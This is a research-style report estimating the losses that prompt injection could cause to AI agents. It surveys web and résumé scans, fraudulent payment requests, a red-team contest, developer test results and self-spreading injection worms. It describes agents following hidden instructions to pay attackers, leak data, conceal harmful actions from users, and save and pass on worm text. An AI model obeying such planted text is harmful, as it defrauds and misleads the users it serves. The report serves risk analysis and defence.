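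Text that manipulates recommendations could lead to larger losses than its similarity to advertising suggests. The security firm Zscaler found a fake version of DeBank, a service that people use to track their cryptocurrency. Hidden text on the site told AI systems to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake site when they also had the real one to compare. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. A user who trusted that answer might log in to the fake site and lose all the cryptocurrency in their wallet.

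In Unit 42's best-known case, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to get an automated reviewer to approve it as an advert. If one had worked, the victims would have been shoppers who had never used an AI agent. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past a working ad-review system.

### Requests for payment

In four of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes in detail, the attacker tries to make an agent spend money. The agent is told to buy a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes for $45 or transfer $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 shows the text of each request but no completed payment.

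Sewani also lists the $5,000 request, found on the same site, and reads its exact amount and step-by-step directions as signs that the attack was ready for use, but a prankster could have written the same thing. Sewani reports no victim either. Because security firms often find the same pages, adding up their reports would count some attempts two or three times.

Zscaler's evidence of criminal intent is stronger. In July 2026 it described a site that posed as documentation for Python software. The operator filled the page with keywords to rank high when a developer, or a developer's agent, searched for help with an error. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as the way to fix the error, with a card payment link and code for sending about the same amount in cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site produced a fake licence key. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with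 ten such projects, one of which leads to the running-shoe page on Unit 42's list.

Zscaler built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models, using no real money. The agent made a payment when it ran on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some coverage nonetheless reported that victims had lost money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions "financial losses". Rescana, a security vendor, writes of "confirmed cryptocurrency payments". The confusion probably arose because the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments. But those payments were larger than the site's price, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* correctly reports that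 none matched the amount requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made it, since the page showed human visitors the same payment request.

The small price may be deliberate. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 could be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that people set for their agents. Small payments also limit each victim's loss. At $3 each, the operator would need more than 300,000 payments to collect $1 million. A scheme like this could cause large total losses only as part of a diffuse wave that reached many agents able to pay without asking for approval.

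### Hidden text in job applications

Planted text is far more common where people know software will read it and have something to gain. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The detector looked for text that a computer could extract but a person could not see, such as white letters on a white background. A language model then checked whether the hidden text was an attempt at manipulation. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

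Over 90% of those contained no instructions. The applicants had hidden extra skills, qualifications or phrases from the job advert. This trick also works on ordinary keyword software and was already present in résumés from 2019. Prompt injection in the sense of planted instructions appeared in roughly 140 résumés, about one in 1,400. That is still almost 90 times the rate Khodayari and Acharya found for web pages. A low average for the web as a whole is therefore a poor guide to how common attacks are in places where an AI system is known to make decisions.

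Both figures for résumés are approximate. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. They also found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that their detectors had cleared. They take this as a sign that the detectors miss little, but the sample is too small to show that. If the detectors had missed hidden text in 2% of the cleared résumés, the true prevalence would be about three times the measured one, yet a sample of 100 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of containing none of the missed cases.

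The study did not examine whether the hidden text got anyone hired. If the text worked, the employer's loss would usually be a wasted interview or, less often, a poor hire.

### Whether attacks are increasing

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Khodayari and Acharya found so few attempts at theft and destruction that a handful of site owners copying one another's jokes might be enough to produce such a rise. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

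Much of the injected text in these scans stays online for years, so each new snapshot mostly counts old injections again. Khodayari and Acharya looked up older copies of the injected pages they found in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. A scam site that lasts two weeks, however, can easily appear and vanish between snapshots.

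Whether hidden text in résumés is increasing depends on whether one measures the share or the number. In the data that go back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned to look for the trick. In their abstract, they emphasise an increase. This is true of the estimated number of such résumés in one of their two datasets, where applications rose faster than the share fell. The number matters more than the share for estimating losses, since each manipulated file is another chance for an attack to succeed.

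Criminals have also started to sell tools for prompt injection. The security firm Proofpoint described this trade in July 2026, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered it in August. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, sellers on closed forums offer programs, from about $150 a month, that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The calendar version is the most worrying, because some mail systems add an invitation to the calendar before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the hidden instructions without anyone clicking anything. In Proofpoint's example, the assistant is told to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction.

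Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that one of the PDF tricks would work. It also notes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers and, like Anthropic, suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to it. Adverts for the tools are not evidence that any buyer has made money from them. But a buyer could recover a year's subscription with one modest theft, and three of the four products deliver their text by email, file or calendar, where no scan of the public web would find it.

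### What the scans leave out

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it excludes mailboxes, shared drives, company chat and most social media. Agents do much of their most sensitive work in those places. The Grok thief used a post on X, and the researchers who demonstrated EchoLeak used an email. A search of Common Crawl would probably have missed both. It would also have missed the poisoned invoice sent to the joinery, which would never have been on a web page.

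Careful attackers can also hide on the open web by showing the planted text only to a particular company's agent and giving crawlers a harmless page. Khodayari and Acharya acknowledge that they could not detect this, and that their list of phrases would miss many injections in other languages, in images or in unusual wording. The most skilful attacks are the least likely to begin with a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions, so the attacks found in the scans are unsophisticated partly because of the search method.

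A count of injected pages also does not show how often agents read them. One page that appears first in the search results for a common programming error could reach more agents than 9,000 neglected blogs. To estimate how often these pages cause losses, researchers would need to know how many agents opened each page, which of them had access to money, data or a command line, and what they did next. Developers and deployers hold that information in the agents' logs.

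## How often agents obey planted instructions in tests

Web scans count planted instructions but show little about how a capable agent responds to a well-made one. Controlled tests show more, because testers choose what the agent reads and check what it does next. In tests from 2026, the attack success rate ranges from 0.1% for one strong model to 91% for one weak model, but a good part of that gap comes from the use of different tests.

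### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan held with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them (3.2%). The success rate was lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are now more useful for studying how attacks behave than for ranking products.

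Each scenario put an agent partway through an ordinary job and gave the participant one place to insert text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The participant controls a marketing email and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, the participant tries to get a coding agent assigned to fix a bug to add a hidden way into the program. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% on coding agents.

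A model that resists most attempts can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5, yet they found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. They found at least one in each of the 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and the success rate of attacks against that model was weak enough to be due to chance. A similar contest in 2025 had suggested that resistance depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are.

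The paper's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested. Gray Swan at least prevented participants from favoring a particular company by hiding the models' names.

### What counted as a success

An attack succeeded in the contest only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply, not a long log of the agent's steps.

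The published rates are too low for estimating losses because they count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals the harmful action. If an agent pays a thief and then mentions the odd payment in its summary, the contest records a failed attack even though the money is gone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. The more resistant models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts and concealed it in 24% to 46% of those. The rate of harmful actions was therefore roughly two to four times the published rate.

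Concealment still affects the size of a loss. If the joinery's assistant had reported a changed account number the same afternoon, the owner could have called the bank. After three weeks, there is probably no money left to recover.

Other conditions also helped the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before the attack, knew the exact action the agent had to take, and faced no penalty for failed attempts. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually doesn't know the conversation or the exact action required. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

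The 3.2% average includes beginners' attempts and first drafts, and a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, so a professional could do considerably better. On the other hand, the organisers switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable. In Kimi K2, the one model they tested both ways, reasoning reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 35% to 30%.

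### What developers report for newer models

AI developers publish a "system card" describing the safety tests for each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, contains results from two quite different tests.

In the first test, Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from its public contests, chosen because they had worked on several models. Fable 5.1 followed the planted instructions 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt. The chance of at least one success rose to 0.7% with ten attempts and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

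Fable 5.1's rate rests on five successes in 7,124 runs, so one more or one fewer would change it by a fifth. The attacks were also written for other models. Anthropic excludes from the comparison any model that contest participants had targeted directly, since attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure how Fable 5.1 would handle the new attacks that a criminal would write to rob its users.

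The second test is closer to that situation. An automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to 18.

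Two less expensive models did better than Fable 5.1. With probes, and with both models using step-by-step reasoning, the attacker broke 11 scenarios on Opus 5 and five on Claude Sonnet 5. A safety feature probably explains much of Fable 5.1's weakness. When a filter detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, it sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of the coding runs in the first test, and the automated attacker had practised on older Claude models. An older model may therefore read the planted text even when the deployer pays for the newest one.

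Anthropic calls the second test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the target's exact set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair for a firm's private agent but weaker for a popular product that an attacker can buy and test at home.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test. A reasonable guess is therefore that a single attempt at one of the contest attacks would succeed against Opus 5.5 at most 0.4% of the time. However, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

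### Results on business tasks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, is a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor started from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. An attack counts as successful if it achieves a goal such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

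Among 22 models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%. Next were Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the stronger Chinese models, was at 50.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4%. The list does not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

The order at the top is uncertain. PromptArmor gives margins of error of 2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.2 for Fable 5.2. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which would mean 5 successful attacks against Carbon and 21 against Fable 5.2. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which probably means it ran each task five times. If the 210 trials were five runs each of 42 tasks, the true uncertainty could be larger than the stated margins, because an agent that falls for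 an attack once is likely to fall for it again.

PromptArmor sells security services and so benefits when agents look unsafe. It also advertises that its benchmark's attacks succeed more often against leading models than any other benchmark's. A benchmark with that aim will favor attacks that work, which makes it more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

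Attack success rates against Opus 5 varied 25-fold across the three tests. The contest attacks worked 0.4% of the time, the automated attacker's 2.7% without probes, and PromptArmor's 10.0%. The tests differ in tasks, attacks, safeguards and scoring, so none of these figures is the model's "real" rate. Anyone using a success rate in a loss estimate first has to decide which test most resembles the attacks and agents in question.

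### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on 15 models to test whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. The results depended on which model the attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

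These results suggest that buying agents from several suppliers gives a business little protection against a skilled attacker, who could develop an attack on the most resistant model and then reuse it on products that run on other models. An attack developed on a weak model works mainly on other weak models.

An important limit of the reruns is that they changed only the model. Each attack kept its original scenario, with the same mailbox or code repository, tools and target action. Real products usually differ in all of these, so an attack written for one company's mail assistant could fail in another's because it refers to a tool that isn't there.

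One contest participant wrote 63 attacks that differed by only a sentence or a few words and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A program could make such changes automatically. A single attack with small variations could therefore plausibly succeed against several products, although the contest never tried one unchanged text on all of them.

The reruns also show why the average success rate can greatly understate the risk of a mass attack. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over all attempts, but a thief would discard the drafts that failed and send out only the one that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half succeeded again. In a setting like the test, a mass mailing of one proven text could therefore succeed about 100 times as often as the published average until somebody detects and blocks it.

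### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that one attempt fails is (1 − *p*), so the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.5%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance rises to over 99%.

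Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and measured results are usually lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 strong attacks. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards, against up to 200 attacks. The table compares these results, and the Opus 5 result above, with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

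| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula works fairly well for ten or fifteen attempts but fails for 100 or more, mainly because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose there are 200 agents, of which one always obeys planted text and 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one agent at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 0.5% chance of success, because every attempt on the same agent has the same result. Real agents are somewhere between this extreme and full independence between attempts.

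Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and with probes on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. All of these roughly 164 successes came from 18 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in 39 of them. The type of task also matters. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, although attacks often succeeded when the same model operated a screen.

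Outside the laboratory, attempts can also change the odds for later ones. Later attempts are less likely to succeed if a developer notices the first few and blocks similar text for all its customers, and more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from failures. In the contest, successes against several models began to rise faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and kept using it.

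Loss estimates also depend on whether the attempts target one agent or many. The formula gives the chance that an attacker eventually gets into a particular firm's agent. If emails go to 100,000 different agents, the expected number of successes is 100,000 times the average success rate, which would be 500 at a rate of 0.5%. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence only changes how far the number in a given year may be from 500.

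### What it costs to find a working attack

Participants in the contest needed an average of 31 attempts per successful attack, ranging from about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 200 against Opus 4.5. The $40,000 in prizes comes to less than $5 per successful attack. Most participants presumably also wanted practice, reputation or fun, so this isn't what a criminal would have to pay for the labor. But finding attacks evidently doesn't require a large organisation.

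Better training of the model can make these attacks harder. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense released in October 2026. The researchers trained an open model on strong attacks generated by another model, teaching it to answer as though the planted text were absent. They then let an automated attacker make up to 800 attempts at each task in AgentDojo, a widely used simulated workplace for agents. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defense of this kind.

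An attacker who gives up on each task after 800 attempts would need at most about 9,100 attempts per successful attack against the new model, and about 1,000 against the old one. Chen and colleagues do not estimate the cost of an attempt. Assuming each attempt uses ten cents of computing, a successful attack would cost up to about $900 against the new model and $100 against the old one. Stopping each search as soon as it succeeds would lower the cost. The cost could be higher for an attacker who, unlike the one in this test, did not know the user's request and the surrounding documents.

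Even $900 is small compared with one $5,000 payment from the joinery, but the operator of the fake Python documentation site would need 300 of its $3 licence fees to recover it. A ninefold increase in cost could therefore end petty schemes while hardly affecting thefts from business accounts. The attacker pays for the search only once and can reuse the result until someone blocks it. This makes popular products the most attractive targets, because they are the easiest to obtain for practice and have the most users to attack afterwards.

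Low attack success rates can be misleading, as they were for Meta-SecAlign. Its developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but attackers who adapted to the defense later succeeded more than 95% of the time. The new defense has faced several adaptive attacks, and none succeeded in more than 13.3% of cases, but the defense's creators chose those attacks.

### Why a success rate is not a loss rate

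Testers give the agent the tool for the harmful action and permission to use it, and they don't require anyone to approve the action. Firms differ in the access they give agents and the approvals they require, so the same model, with the same attack success rate, can be nearly harmless in one firm and dangerous in another.

The tests also leave out mail filters that might remove a message before the agent sees it, and bank checks and refunds that might limit the loss afterwards.

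These benchmarks count every successful attack equally, regardless of how much harm it would do. Marking an email as read and making an unauthorised payment each count as one success. A 2% success rate could mean that an agent occasionally follows trivial planted instructions or that it occasionally sends customers' records to strangers, so severity has to be estimated from other evidence.

The tests understate the risk in some ways. Many deployers use older or cheaper models than the top-ranked ones, and a firm that builds its own agent may have nothing like Anthropic's probes. The contest also gave attackers only one turn, whereas a patient attacker could send an assistant several messages over a week. On the other hand, most planted text in circulation is far cruder than a contest entry, and the models that Khodayari and Acharya tested on real web pages obeyed it in only 1.6% of runs.

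The expected loss in the poisoned-invoice example depends heavily on which test supplies the obedience rate. Agents in the example obeyed 2% of the 2,000 invoices they read, causing a loss of $75,000. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% on the contest attacks, the expected loss would be $3,750. At Fable 5.2's rate of 10.0% in FrontierBreach, it would be $375,000. If the attacker had tested one text until it worked half the time, the expected loss would be close to $1.9 million. These three figures hold only if approval rules and banks keep stopping the same share of payments. That is doubtful for the largest figure, because a bank that receives 1,000 transfers to the same new account has a good chance of noticing.

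## How losses could spread and accumulate across many agents

A success rate describes one attempt on one agent. The combined loss across thousands of agents also depends on whether attackers compromise them separately or together, whether a compromised agent passes the attack on, and how many attackers find the work profitable.

### The arithmetic of correlation

Real agents lie somewhere between full independence and dependence on a single flaw, because they share models and weaknesses but their tools and permissions differ from firm to firm. The pairwise correlation, ρ, measures how closely the compromise of one agent is linked to the compromise of another. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if either both are compromised or neither is.

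Suppose attackers compromise each of *N* agents with probability *p* in a given year. The variance of the compromised share is

*p*(1 − *p*) [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of agents grows, so independent losses average out over a large group. The first term does not depend on the number of agents.

If 100,000 agents each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and each compromise costs $1,000, then on average 1,000 agents are compromised and losses are $1 million a year, whatever the correlation between agents. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of the annual loss is about $31,000, so the total falls between $0.9 million and $1.1 million in almost every year. If the correlation ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is about $2.2 million, more than twice the average loss.

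With a correlation of only 0.05, if one agent has been compromised, the chance that another has been too is about 6% instead of 1%. Even a correlation of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation of losses to $316,000, ten times what it would be if agents were compromised independently.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad the worst years are. At ρ = 0.05, the same average and standard deviation could come from a $6 million attack about one year in six, with no losses in other years. They could also come from 99 years with losses of about $776,000 each and one year in which a shared flaw brings the total to $23 million. A deployer or insurer with ten years of records could easily recognise the first pattern but have no record of a $23 million year.

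### The part that does not average out

One way to measure such bad years is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use it to study large groups of agents that share a model. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own.

In their simplest model, each agent's loss has two parts. One is a shared shock, which costs *M* per agent and occurs with probability *q*. The other is independent of what happens to other agents and averages μ. If *t* is the share of cases counted as the tail, and *q* is no larger than *t*, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large group approaches

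*Mq*/*t* + μ

The expected loss per agent is *Mq* + μ. In the example with one $23 million year per century, the shared flaw adds about $224 per agent in that year, and independent losses average $7.76 per agent, so the expected loss is $10 per agent. The formula for the worst 5% of years gives an average loss of about $52 per agent, or $5.2 million in total. A direct count gives the same result, since the five worst years in a century are one of $23 million and four of $776,000.

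Adding more agents would not reduce the $52, though without the shared shock it would fall toward the ordinary average. Nagaraj and Lee call this remainder a floor and conclude that lowering it requires limiting dependence on a common model before anything goes wrong.

However, using different models may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to one another. If each agent passes on half of its peers' average behavior, the floor doubles. If agents defer more to their peers under stress, losses become correlated even when the agents share no model, prompt or tool.

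These are mathematical results, and the numbers are illustrative. The monograph describes fitting the model to data from real deployments as the central open problem. Some conclusions also follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, detection cannot reduce irreversible losses in the model because the model assumes that detection comes too late to stop them. That assumption fits a leaked mailbox, but not a bank transfer that someone spots within the hour.

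### Injections that copy themselves

Losses can be correlated because agents share a flaw, or because an injection makes each compromised agent send it to others, as a computer worm does. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found such self-spreading injections in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In the simplest example, an email led an assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, which would pass the same instructions to any assistant that read the reply. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had found the problem in June and knew of no case outside its training environments. It now trains new models to resist these injections.

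In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a more dangerous version and tested it on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the altered Cline package installed. Their worm gets an agent to save the attacker's text among its standing instructions, so the text survives a restart. After restarting, the agent carries out the attacker's task and passes the text on in group chats.

The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw on an isolated machine with a simulated chat channel. They tried three delivery routes (a web page, an add-on and a direct message), three harmful tasks and five models, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the victim saved the text, carried out the task and passed the worm on. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons were the most effective route, at 82%.

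These rates are for up to three attempts per victim, each with up to eight turns of conversation. On the first attempt, the worm succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time. The tested models are also older than today's best, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### AgentWorm's forecast for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how far the worm could spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number in use in April 2026. Their model assumes that each agent has five contacts per "interaction cycle" and that any agent can meet any other. In each cycle, owners clean up either 5% or 50% of the infected agents. Cleaned agents can catch the worm again, and the outbreak levels off when new infections balance cleanups.

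The study uses the symbol R₀ for two different quantities. One is the number of new infections each infected agent causes in one cycle, calculated as contacts multiplied by the success rate. This gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. A reproduction number ordinarily counts new infections over the whole time an agent stays infected, which averages 20 cycles if owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle.

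The second quantity takes cleanup into account, after converting both rates from separate cycles to continuous time:

R₀ = ln(1 + contacts × success rate) / −ln(1 − cleanup rate)

With 5% cleanup, this is 1.10/0.051, or about 21, for Kimi-K2.5 and about 32 for Minimax-M2.5. With 50% cleanup, the values fall to 1.6 and 2.4. The study's statement that any R₀ above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak applies to this second quantity. The worm can still spread when the first quantity is below 1, because an agent that infects 0.63 others per cycle for 20 cycles infects about 13 in total.

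The share of agents infected in the long run is 1 − 1/R₀. The table compares the study's results with those from two other ways of calculating this share. One uses the per-cycle rates without converting them. The other follows the outbreak cycle by cycle and chooses contacts at random, so some messages reach agents that already have the worm.

| Method | Infected with 5% cleanup | Infected with 50% cleanup |
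|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm's converted rates | 95–97% | 37–58% |
| Unconverted rates | 98–99% | 75–88% |
| Cycle by cycle | 94–95% | 58–65% |

The calculation method hardly affects the result when cleanup is slow, but it makes a large difference when cleanup is fast. With one contact per cycle, a 63% success rate and 50% cleanup, the outbreak dies out in the study but levels off at about 16% of agents in the cycle-by-cycle calculation.

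The success rates come from experiments, but the number of contacts, the cleanup rates and the even mixing are assumptions. A cycle also has no fixed length, so the "seven or eight cycles" to near-saturation could take an afternoon or two months. *AgentWorm* measured spread along chains of up to five agents, and the direct-message version passed through only three on average because each agent reworded the text and weakened it. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which tests self-spreading text over successive generations of agents, explains that this weakening matters because exponential growth requires the text to stay contagious from one agent to the next.

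The forecast is too low in one respect, because the study counts an attack as failed when an agent refuses the harmful task but still passes the worm on. Counting every agent that spread the worm raises the per-cycle figures to between 2.75 and 4.75. Most of the study's other simplifications make it easier for the worm to spread than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages, that people may notice odd requests, and that spread would be slower than in their tests.

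*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counted infections in a simulated network instead of assuming a number of contacts. Agents infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, far fewer than the 21 to 32 in AgentWorm's slow-cleanup case. A few widely read agents caused a large share of the infections. In such a network, many outbreaks would end by chance after a few victims, and screening the most widely read agents would prevent a disproportionate share of the spread.

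A large outbreak could occur even if each infected agent infects only 1.3 others on average. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard network model without cleanup, in which an outbreak that takes off reaches a share *S* of agents given by *S* = 1 − e^(−R*S*), where R is that average. The outbreak reaches 42% of agents at R = 1.3, 82% at R = 2.1, and almost none below R = 1. Dividing the agents into ten equal, isolated groups would limit an outbreak that started in one group to a tenth of the size, but an attacker could email all ten groups.

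Neither simulation shows how often deployed agents exchange messages. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which develops a related infection model, lists contact and recovery rates among the quantities that experiments still need to measure. Suppose an infected email assistant writes to 50 people before its owner notices the worm, and recipients' assistants follow the worm's instructions 10% of the time. If 5% of recipients use such an assistant, each infection causes an average of 0.25 new ones and the worm dies out. If 60% do, each causes an average of three. Once adoption passes 20%, each infection causes more than one new infection on average, so the worm can keep spreading.

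This threshold gives some support to a scenario that the security writer Miessler described in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* in August 2026. In it, an attacker collects addresses for months and waits until most people have AI reading their mail. If attackers did wait like this, seeing no worms while adoption is low would provide little reassurance about later years.

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session. When Zhang and colleagues ran OpenClaw's tools in it, the worm's success rate fell to zero. None of the 82 public configuration files they could read had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the finding suggests that many owners rely on the defaults.

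The forecast also covers only the number of infections, not their cost. If 38,000 owners each spent an hour on cleanup at $80 an hour, the cost would be about $3 million. If the worm also stole passwords or customer files, the cost could be many times higher, but the infection model provides no way to estimate how much higher.

### Forced trades are not losses

Loss estimates can also come out large because they multiply the wrong quantity. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how false text affects agents that trade shares. Some US brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts. The main test agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and made roughly 10,000 decisions about 15 US stocks.

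Ordinary prompt injections changed the agent's decision only 14% of the time, while fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. An invented report of a chief executive's arrest, for example, contains no instruction, so an agent that sells in response is following its owner's strategy on false evidence. Most of the danger in this study therefore comes from misinformation and should not be counted in an estimate of injection losses.

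The researchers also replayed two months of market data for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. A post with false good news led it to place orders worth about $16,000. If 100,000 such agents read the same post, the orders it triggered would total about $1.6 billion.

An agent that buys $16,000 of shares still owns shares worth about $16,000. Its owner loses only the extra amount paid because the order was rushed, plus any later fall in the shares' value. Wang and Saxena estimate the extra amount at $5 to $20. A single injection raised the account's final value by an average of $30 after false good news and $125 after false bad news, but these changes are mostly market noise. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average because the stocks happened to rise. Repeated false bad news left them $309 worse off, and in both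 cases the owners had taken risks they did not choose.

The attacker's gain is also small, estimated at about $10 per agent, or about $1 million across the $1.6 billion of orders. To collect it, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents, which requires capital and a brokerage account.

That estimate could be much too low for a large simultaneous attack. When many agents trade within seconds of one another, their orders move the price more than proportionally, an effect the study did not simulate. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account, briefly reduced the value of the S&P 500 by an estimated $136 billion. That figure is the fall in market value, not the total of investors' realized losses, but anyone who sold at the bottom had a real loss.

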